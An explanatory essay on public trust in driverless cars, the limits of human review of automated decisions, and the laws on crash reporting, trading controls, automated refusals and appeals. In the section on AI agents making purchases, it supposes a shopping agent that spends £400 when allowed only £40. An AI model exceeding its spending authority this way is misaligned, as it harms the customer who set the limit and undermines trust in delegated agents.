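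AAA's survey keeps its wording from year to year, which makes it more useful for following changes. The share of drivers who were afraid of self-driving cars rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, according to Automotive Fleet, and was still 66% in 2024, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024). The rise came before Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, so that crash can't explain it. The share who would trust the cars rose from 9% in 2024 to 13% in 2025, but the margin of error is 4.4 percentage points, so this 4-point rise could be chance.

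People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with the idea than those who haven't. Pew found that 40% of riders would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. But riders chose to ride, so they may have been more comfortable to begin with. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had ridden in one, compared with 3.1% of those with some college education, and better-educated people were more comfortable regardless of whether they had ridden. Asking riders whether they changed their minds partly avoids this problem. In a survey by the car-market firm Cox Automotive, 83% said their view of the cars had improved after a ride, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to offer rides to people at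 random.

Cox's sample may be unusual, though. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* reports that 18% of Cox's respondents said they had used a robotaxi. Only 5% in Pew's survey said they had ridden in a driverless car, and 7% in Batur and Pendyala's. Eighteen per cent of American adults is nearly 50 million people. At the 400,000 rides a week it reported in February 2026, Waymo would need more than two years to give each of them one ride, or more than one year if they all travelled in pairs. Some respondents may have counted other kinds of car, or the survey may have reached too many enthusiasts.

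The best evidence on whether trust follows the safety record comes from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026). The foundation surveyed about 2,000 people a year and showed them a video explaining the levels of automation. Trust rose in Level 2 systems, which need a driver to watch the road, and fell in Levels 4 and 5, which don't. These results suggest that trust moved in the wrong direction, because in the same years Waymo's Level 4 cars went from having almost no public record to having far fewer crashes than human drivers, while the IIHS warns that many drivers trust Level 2 too much.

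That conclusion needs some care, because respondents were rating Level 4 and Level 5 cars in general, not Waymo's. Level 4 includes cars from companies that have published no mileage, and nobody has yet built a Level 5 car, so low trust in Level 5 is sensible. The foundation also prints its question in two forms, one about trust in the technology to reduce the likelihood of a crash and the other about trust in a vehicle "in avoiding a crash". A driver could expect fewer crashes overall and still doubt that the car would avoid a particular one. The foundation suggests that news about robotaxis' misbehaviour lowered trust, but it didn't test this.

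Some people may know the cars' safety record but want something besides fewer crashes. Of the people in Cox's survey who had never ridden, 64% wanted the car to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would probably satisfy most of them if they had heard of it and believed it. But 61% also said they would be uncomfortable without a human driver, and a lower crash rate would not change that. Discomfort may also reflect worries unrelated to crashes. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) describes a study in which about 85% of 4,631 Americans expected the cars to destroy jobs, and willingness to ride was related to such fears.

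Trust also depends on what people would use the car for. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports that 54% of vehicle owners have high trust in the car for collecting food, but only 31% for transporting children. The car is no more likely to crash with a child on board, but people can reasonably want stronger evidence when more is at stake. Their answers therefore measure willingness to take a risk as well as beliefs about the car.

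Surveys about automated investing and AI shopping are even harder to interpret, because the same wording can cover software with very different amounts of discretion. "Would you trust AI with your savings?" could refer to a robo-adviser (a service that keeps a client's money in a planned mix of funds) or to an agent that picks shares. Someone who says she trusts AI to shop may only trust it to suggest shoes. A useful question would specify who makes the payment, how much the software can spend and whether the customer can undo the purchase. The question in the survey of Instacart users was clear, but it was about whether different prices were fair, not whether people trusted the pricing software.

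Even a well-worded survey can't show that trust is deserved, because respondents mostly can't observe what would justify it. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about a 1 in 53,000 chance of one on a five-mile trip. In a fleet ten times as dangerous, the chance would be 1 in 5,300, so more than 99.9% of passengers would still arrive without such a crash and would probably think better of driverless cars. Riders can judge comfort, punctuality and driving manners, but the difference between a safe fleet and a dangerous one only appears over millions of miles.

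### The person left to watch

Many people say they would feel safer if a person could step in, and 74% of respondents in Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why that arrangement often works poorly. Designers regard the operator as unreliable, so they automate everything they can and leave the operator mainly to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

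People are bad at both monitoring an automated system and taking over when it fails. Even a motivated observer struggles to pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Operators who no longer do the work by hand lose the skill, but still have to use it in the unusual situations the machine can't handle. If the machine makes decisions faster than they can follow, or uses more information than they can take in, they can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Better software can make these problems worse because it gives people less practice and more reason to look away. Researchers call this loss of attention *automation complacency*.

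Studies of drivers support Bainbridge. In *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 volunteers and filmed them driving. Half had a car that could keep itself in the centre of its lane while controlling its speed. By the end of the month, drivers using that system were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of inattention, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The group was tiny, and the same system might still prevent crashes by keeping an inattentive driver in her lane. The AAA Foundation cites research suggesting that Level 2 systems can improve safety when drivers use them properly.

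The risk is that the driver and the software miss the same thing. The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes in early 2024 in which Ford cars were using partial automation. According to Yanni India News' *Ford BlueCruise Linked To 3 Deaths* (2026), neither the driver nor the system braked or steered before impact in either crash. Two crashes are too few to show how often this happens, but they illustrate why the driver and the software are not independent safeguards, because the driver watches less closely when the software usually works.

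### People and AI deciding together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) to compare people alone, AI alone, and the two together. They measured the differences with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

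Whether combining people with AI helped depended on which was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a gain of 0.46 when the person was better and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%, figures that *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) also quotes. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Presumably people could tell when the AI was wrong about birds but not about reviews because they were better at the bird task themselves.

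The average may not apply as well today. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023, and that most of the AI systems were simple classifiers. But the loss reappeared in *AutoAnalysis*, for which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) and again did worse than whichever was better alone, people or AI (*g* = −0.35). If scores follow a normal curve, −0.35 means that a randomly chosen score from people working with AI would beat a randomly chosen score from the better side about 40% of the time.

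Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second result is based on much less data than the first. The experiments varied greatly, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the task. That fits the bird example, but the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

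Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This can be consistent with the experiments cited by Lumbroso, in which explanations made people accept right and wrong advice alike. If the AI is better than people at the task, anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their scores, even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes. Lumbroso also cites work on what does help people spot mistakes, such as a source they can check.

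A little algebra shows why it is so hard to improve on a good system. Suppose the software gets a share *e* of decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of these errors, but also overrules a share *w* of the correct decisions. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, her review helps only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

If the software is wrong 20% of the time and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors, she does more good than harm as long as she overrules fewer than 15% of its correct decisions. If the software is wrong only 1% of the time, that limit falls to 0.6%, so a reviewer who is merely careful will probably make the results worse.

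The strongest case for review is that missing an error often does more harm than wrongly overruling a good decision. If it does 100 times as much harm, the limit in the second example rises from 0.6% to 61%. Stopping an order for a few minutes may cost a bank very little, while letting a mistaken one through can cost it millions. Experiments that score every answer equally don't account for this difference, so they are better evidence against routine review than against a check for rare disasters.

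Reviewers can also introduce errors. Lumbroso describes a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges received a risk score for each offender and could decide how to use it. They used that discretion differently for offenders of different races who had identical scores. They did not have to record their reasons, so the pattern became visible only when researchers analysed many cases together.

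### Cover for bad systems

Human review that doesn't work can be worse than none. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green studied 41 policies and found that they rely on people to do things that evidence suggests they generally can't. He argues that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026). An agency that would hesitate to let a poor algorithm decide alone can adopt it if an official must sign off each result, even if the official approves nearly everything.

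Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public would then review both. Green writes about government, but a shop could use a reviewer as an excuse in the same way. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking anyone who mentions a "human in the loop" what effect that person has on the decisions.

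The reviewer may also be blamed when the system fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on the person nearest to an automated system, though that person had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits this description well. In March 2018 one of its self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one the year before. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the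 driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

She deserved some of the blame because she wasn't doing her job. But Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier why somebody in that seat would eventually look away, and only Uber could change the software or put the second person back. Blaming the nearest person is therefore a poor way to hold people accountable, because it doesn't reach anyone who can prevent the next failure. The assistant who gave a Waymo the wrong answer about a school bus could be blamed in the same way.

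### When review works

People can catch serious errors. The exchanges cancelled thousands of trades at absurd prices after the flash crash, and a Citigroup trader cancelled the mistaken order after dismissing warnings about it. Better evidence comes from medicine. In a Swedish trial of more than 80,000 women, reported by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) in *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Screen Reading versus Standard Double Reading*, software scored each breast X-ray for risk. Two radiologists then read the riskiest images and one read the rest. With 44% less reading, they found 244 cancers among about 40,000 women, compared with 203 in a group of the same size where two radiologists read every image. The trial shows that people can do better by concentrating on fewer cases, but not whether the radiologists improved on the software, because no group had the software decide alone.

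In each of these successes, the reviewers had time to think, information that the software lacked or had misused, the authority to change the result, and few enough cases to look at each one properly. The check becomes much weaker if any one of these is missing.

Lack of time alone rules out human review of a car's emergency braking, because the decision can't wait even a second. The driver has the information and authority to intervene, but she may have spent the past hour with nothing to do. People are more useful before and after the emergency. Engineers can decide which roads the car may use, and staff can watch recordings of its hardest braking the next day, when they have an hour for each one.

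A trading desk can't review 200 orders a second, but it can review the unusual ones. Suppose a firm holds every order above £20 million until a second person approves it, and five orders a day are that large. The reviewer can spend a few minutes comparing each order's total value with the client's instruction, and the trader must not be able to override a refusal. If the firm lowered the threshold to £200,000 and 2,000 orders a day needed approval, the reviewer would have about 14 seconds for each in an eight-hour day and would soon be clicking through them, as Citigroup's trader did.

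A refund appeal is the easiest of the three to review well. Suppose a shop's software refuses 1,000 refunds a day, 50 of them wrongly. Fifty customers appeal, 20 of them rightly. A staff member reverses 80% of the wrong refusals she reviews, but also 10% of the correct ones, and spends ten minutes on each case.

| | Staff review every refusal | Staff review appeals only |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 50 |
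| Wrong refusals corrected | 40 | 16 |
| Refunds paid by mistake | 95 | 3 |
| Working time | 167 hours | 8 hours |

Appeals improve the review because customers who know they are right are more likely to complain. Of the refusals the reviewer sees, 40% are wrong instead of 5%, and the customer can send evidence the software didn't have, such as a photograph of the broken lamp. One employee can do the work in a day. But 30 customers lost money and never appealed, perhaps because they didn't know they could or because the lamp cost only £12. The shop would find out about them only if staff also checked a random sample of uncontested refusals.

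## Reports, controls and appeals required by law

The law can require a shop to tell customers that they can appeal, since an appeals desk is no use to those who don't know this. It can also require companies to report failures, limit what their software does while it runs, and pay for its errors. These duties mostly support limited loss and answerability, the conditions for which a good track record provides the weakest evidence.

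### Crash reports and permits in America

Since 2021, NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, has required companies that make or run driverless cars to report crashes. The current version of this requirement, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies if the software was driving at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

| Crash involving a driverless car | Deadline for the report |
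|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Five days after the company learns of it |
| Any other crash with more than $1,000 of damage, or with less if the driverless car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | The 15th of the following month |
| Any other crash, such as a light bump from behind | No report |

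Under the order, a crash must be reported even if the driverless car touched nothing, as long as someone alleges that the car contributed to it. The order therefore covers a collision between two other cars avoiding a robotaxi, which Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out. Companies must report what they hear from any source, including the news, before they have verified it. The penalty can reach $27,874 a day for each violation.

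Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report deaths and hospital cases. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that companies had to keep staff available at weekends to meet that deadline, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. The longer deadline therefore seems to do little harm. The $1,000 threshold is more debatable, because companies no longer have to report light bumps from behind, which might be the first sign that a software update was making cars brake too abruptly.

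The biggest gap is mileage, which the IIHS needed to calculate crash rates for Cruise and Zoox. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* confirms that companies don't have to report their mileage or the size of their fleets. Reporting mileage would be cheap. NHTSA expects reports on driverless cars from 67 companies a year and puts the labour cost at $126.29 an hour. If each company spent two hours a month reporting its miles, the total would be about $203,000 a year. But in 2026, after considering 14 public comments, NHTSA decided not to change the order, which runs until April 2028.

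Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the description of the crash. An outsider would need all three to judge whether a new software version has a fault.

California also controls which driverless cars may use its roads. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use, and the state's utilities commission licenses companies to carry passengers. If the department finds a danger to the public, it can suspend a permit at once, as it did with Cruise, without having to prove a defect in court. For years the police had nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law. Since July 2026, a state law passed in 2024 has let them send the manufacturer a notice of the violation. These notices can give the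 department a record of dangerous driving that caused no crash, such as passing a stopped school bus.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher safety standard than that of the average driver. It requires the government to write safety principles designed to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is closer to the sober, attentive driver a passenger might want, but regulators will have the same trouble as Waymo in measuring how often such drivers crash.

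The Act also changes who is responsible for the driving. Before a car may legally drive itself, a company called the authorised self-driving entity must take responsibility for how it drives. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the person in the driver's seat has committed no offence. She must still take over when the car gives a proper signal to do so, and she remains responsible for things like insurance. A robotaxi with nobody in that seat needs a licensed operator. This should make it harder to blame the nearest person for a failure only the company could have prevented. The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information or give false information, which was the central problem in the Cruise case.

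In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilots from spring 2026 and bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The Act's rules on who is responsible are well designed, but there is no evidence yet of how well they work.

### Order checks and kill functions

In the United States, the SEC's 2010 market access rule requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange and block any that exceed a customer's credit limit or the broker's own capital limit, or that look like mistakes. Brokers must control these checks themselves, and the chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital. The rule already applied to Knight when its forgotten code ran, so the legal duty alone didn't stop the orders.

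EU firms have similar duties under MiFID II, the main law on financial markets, and a detailed standard, RTS 6. They must test algorithms before use, watch them in real time with alerts that arrive within five seconds, and have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unfilled orders. A kill function can't undo completed trades. If a faulty program has bought 40,000 shares and has orders out for another 10,000, the kill function cancels only the orders for 10,000. The firm still owns the 40,000 shares and loses £40,000 if the price falls by a pound.

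ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published on 26 February 2026, explains how national regulators should apply these rules. It isn't binding, but it specifically addresses the weaknesses that investigators found at Citigroup. Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA recommends adding *soft blocks*, which warn the trader but let her override them. If a firm sets a soft block at £15 million and a hard block at £20 million, the soft block produces a warning for an order of £17 million, and the hard block stops an order of £25 million. The trader must not be able to get the larger order through by splitting it in two. ESMA also wants firms to check the whole order as well as the slices an execution algorithm makes from it. Otherwise a firm could sell £500 million of shares by mistake in 500 slices of £1 million, each within a £2 million limit.

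An order counts as algorithmic trading if a program chose its price, timing or quantity, even if a person authorised it. A firm therefore can't avoid the rules or the tests they require by having a trader approve its orders.

Several of ESMA's recommendations concern stability. Firms must test again after any material change, and ESMA suggests that this include retraining a learned model. It also warns that small adjustments can add up. If a program increased its order sizes by 2% every week, no single change would look important, but after a year the orders would be 2.8 times as large. Firms must also show that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months, a useful minimum that could be exceeded in a crisis.

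The EU's AI Act adds little to the regulation of AI-based trading, because it does not currently class such trading as high-risk. ESMA therefore relies on the older trading rules and recommends that firms cover AI in their annual self-assessments. A firm that rents an algorithm remains fully responsible for complying with these rules and must be able to stop the algorithm without the supplier's consent.

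### Circuit breakers and a stop for faulty AI

A kill function stops one firm's orders, whereas a circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone. In the United States, trading across the market stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes at 13% below, and for the rest of the day at 20% below. The 15-minute halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. Individual shares also have price bands based on their average price over the previous five minutes. If a share's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

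A pause gives firms time to find faulty programs and buyers time to notice that prices are too low. The main objection is that traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it. In January 2016, China introduced circuit breakers that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. They closed the market on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended them. Because the two thresholds were so close together, this is better evidence against that design than against circuit breakers in general. The American circuit breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020, and trading resumed after 15 minutes each time.

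Breeden raised a market-wide stop for faulty AI only as a question for research, though Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* presents it as a project. Existing circuit breakers would react to a crash caused by AI, since they depend only on prices. A separate switch for AI would help if it acted before prices had fallen far, or if it stopped the AI agents and let everyone else keep trading. To stop only the agents, exchanges would need to know which orders came from them, and the codes in European transaction reports don't show this. Stopping the agents could also remove buyers when the market most needed them.

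Breeden doubts that people can approve every agent action and thinks more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability may be needed. Some industry experts agree. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members' views that human review may not be practical everywhere and that firms should rehearse crises and report AI incidents in a standard form. Members also discussed fixed boundaries between a model's reasoning and the actions a system may take, similar to the rules that already cap a trading program's orders. None of this is official policy. In January, Members of Parliament complained that British regulators' "wait-and-see approach" exposed the public to serious harm, and in April the regulators agreed to take steps.

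### Automated refusals, rankings and prices

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. If the company relies on a contract or agreement, the person can ask for a human to review the decision, and can give their side and contest it. A shop's refusal to let someone pay in instalments may well be serious enough for Article 22 to apply, but the order in which it lists running shoes almost certainly isn't.

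Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made Article 22 harder to avoid. In the first, from December 2023, a German woman who had failed to get a loan asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could have refused to explain the score because the lender made the decision, and the lender couldn't have explained how the score was calculated.

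In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who had failed a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet and so couldn't get a phone contract for €10 a month. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. This resembles Lumbroso's proposal that an AI agent should record what would have reversed each choice. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show them to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

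In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its digital omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states seem to have shared this concern. A compromise text from April, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition but clarifies that a company could use the contract exception even when a person could have made the same decision. That would make automated refusals easier to justify, though customers could still contest them. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance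 but raise privacy concerns* reports, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to state in their terms the main criteria their recommenders use to rank products, and why some matter more than others. If expected profit is one of the most important criteria, the terms should say so. This is one of the few rules that help a shopper judge whether a ranking is designed to serve her aim, but she has to look for the information in the terms and conditions. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling. These duties don't apply to a shop that sells only its own goods.

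New York requires a more visible notice. Since November 2025, shops that use personal data to set an individual's price have generally had to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". A shop can face a penalty of up to $1,000 for each violation. Customers can't learn from the notice which data the shop used or whether they are paying more than other people. The notice probably wouldn't have revealed Instacart's price tests either, if the company assigned customers to prices at random, as it claimed.

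### When an AI agent buys the wrong thing

If a customer tells her AI agent to buy a kettle for up to £40 and it buys a £400 coffee machine, she may well be bound by the contract. The shop received a normal order and has done nothing wrong. Nearly every American state has adopted a model law under which electronic agents can make a contract even if no person reviewed their actions.

In Britain she can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery, so she could return the coffee machine. But this right doesn't cover food that spoils quickly or hotel rooms for particular dates. If the agent orders 50 litres of milk or books the wrong weekend in Lisbon, she has to recover the money from someone other than the seller.

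Her bank generally has to refund payments she didn't authorise, but it is unclear whether the £400 payment counts as authorised, because she gave the agent access to her account but permission to spend only £40. She could also claim against the company that supplied the agent, but would probably have to show that it broke its contract or was careless. Breeden names consent, disputes and liability for wrong purchases among the biggest issues for regulators and industry, and said in June that the British Treasury planned to consult on payments by agents. A card with a £40 limit would have avoided the dispute, because the bank would have refused the payment.

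### Three appeals

Suppose a robotaxi breaks a pedestrian's leg and he loses £30,000 in earnings and care costs. A British law of 2018 requires the insurer of a car that was driving itself to compensate him. He must prove that the car caused the accident, but not that its software was defective or that anyone was careless. If a court finds him 25% to blame for stepping out, he gets £22,500. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, which is much better placed than he is to argue about software.

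Someone injured in a driverless car crash in California would normally have to prove carelessness or a defect to win compensation. The company must be able to pay up to $5 million in damages, so evidence is a bigger problem than the company's ability to pay. The company has to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration if the injured person went to hospital, but it may ask to keep the description confidential. The injured person would probably have to sue to get the car's recordings.

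In the second case, another firm's faulty program pushes a share from £10 to £6, and a trading fund's program automatically sells 10,000 shares at the lower price, losing the fund £40,000. The fund can ask the exchange to cancel the trade as an obvious error, generally within 30 minutes on American exchanges. If the price had fallen only to £9.90, the trade would probably stand and the fund would lose £1,000. After Knight's failure, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of about 150 affected stocks. The exchange has good reason to be strict, because cancelling a trade can hurt an innocent buyer. Someone who bought at £6 and resold at £9 would still have to deliver shares she no longer had. Regulators may later fine the firm responsible, but the fine usually doesn't go to the fund.

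Suppose a marketplace's software suspends an honest seller in the EU who earns €100 a day. Under the Digital Services Act, the marketplace must tell her why, including whether software made the decision. Unless it is a small company, it must also give her at least six months to complain free of charge, and it can't leave the decision on her complaint entirely to software. If she loses, she can go to an independent dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide. By the time it decides, she may have lost more than €9,000, and the marketplace doesn't have to follow the decision. She can still go to court, but that takes longer.

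An older EU regulation on platforms and business users gives sellers some overlapping protection. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, member states want to repeal parts of it. The April compromise would keep the regulation's rules on ranking and on platforms treating their own products differently from other sellers' products.

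### Costs and compliance

The case against such rules is strongest when they delay technology that works. Waymo drove about 100 million driverless miles in the first half of 2026. Based on its published crash rates, human drivers would have had about 310 more injury crashes over that distance. A permit system that kept such a fleet off the road for six months could therefore do a lot of harm. The case against delaying a company that has published no mileage is much weaker, because nobody knows whether the delay would prevent crashes or cause them.

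Reporting costs far less. NHTSA expects its order to produce 9,574 reports a year, including those on driver-assistance systems. It expects them to take 19,208 hours of work and cost $2.4 million, or about $250 a report. The agency's previous estimate was 31,319 hours. The figure fell partly because of the looser rules and partly because of experienced staff and better estimates. The expense seems worthwhile, since the IIHS relied on these reports to check Waymo's record.

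The costs of European data law are larger and harder to assess. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, reports that the package's supporters expect it to save €5 billion by 2029, about €11 for each person in the EU. That figure includes savings from simpler cookie and data-sharing rules, so it is a poor measure of what Article 22 costs. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) blames regulators more than the text of the law. It argues that they have stretched the GDPR into a "law of everything" and would interpret new exemptions narrowly. If so, companies may avoid useful automation because they can't predict what a regulator will allow.

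Evidence on whether companies obey these rules is patchy. After a review in 2024, ESMA found that most trading firms had order checks, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". Under earlier versions of the crash-reporting order, some companies confused driverless systems with driver assistance, and NHTSA is still correcting the data. After the European Commission opened an investigation into the marketplace AliExpress, the company made binding commitments in 2025 to be more open about its recommendations. These cases show that regulators find problems when they investigate, but they don't show how many of the companies that haven't been investigated comply. In New York, for example, an outsider can check whether a shop displays the pricing notice, but can't easily tell whether a shop without one is using personal data to set prices.
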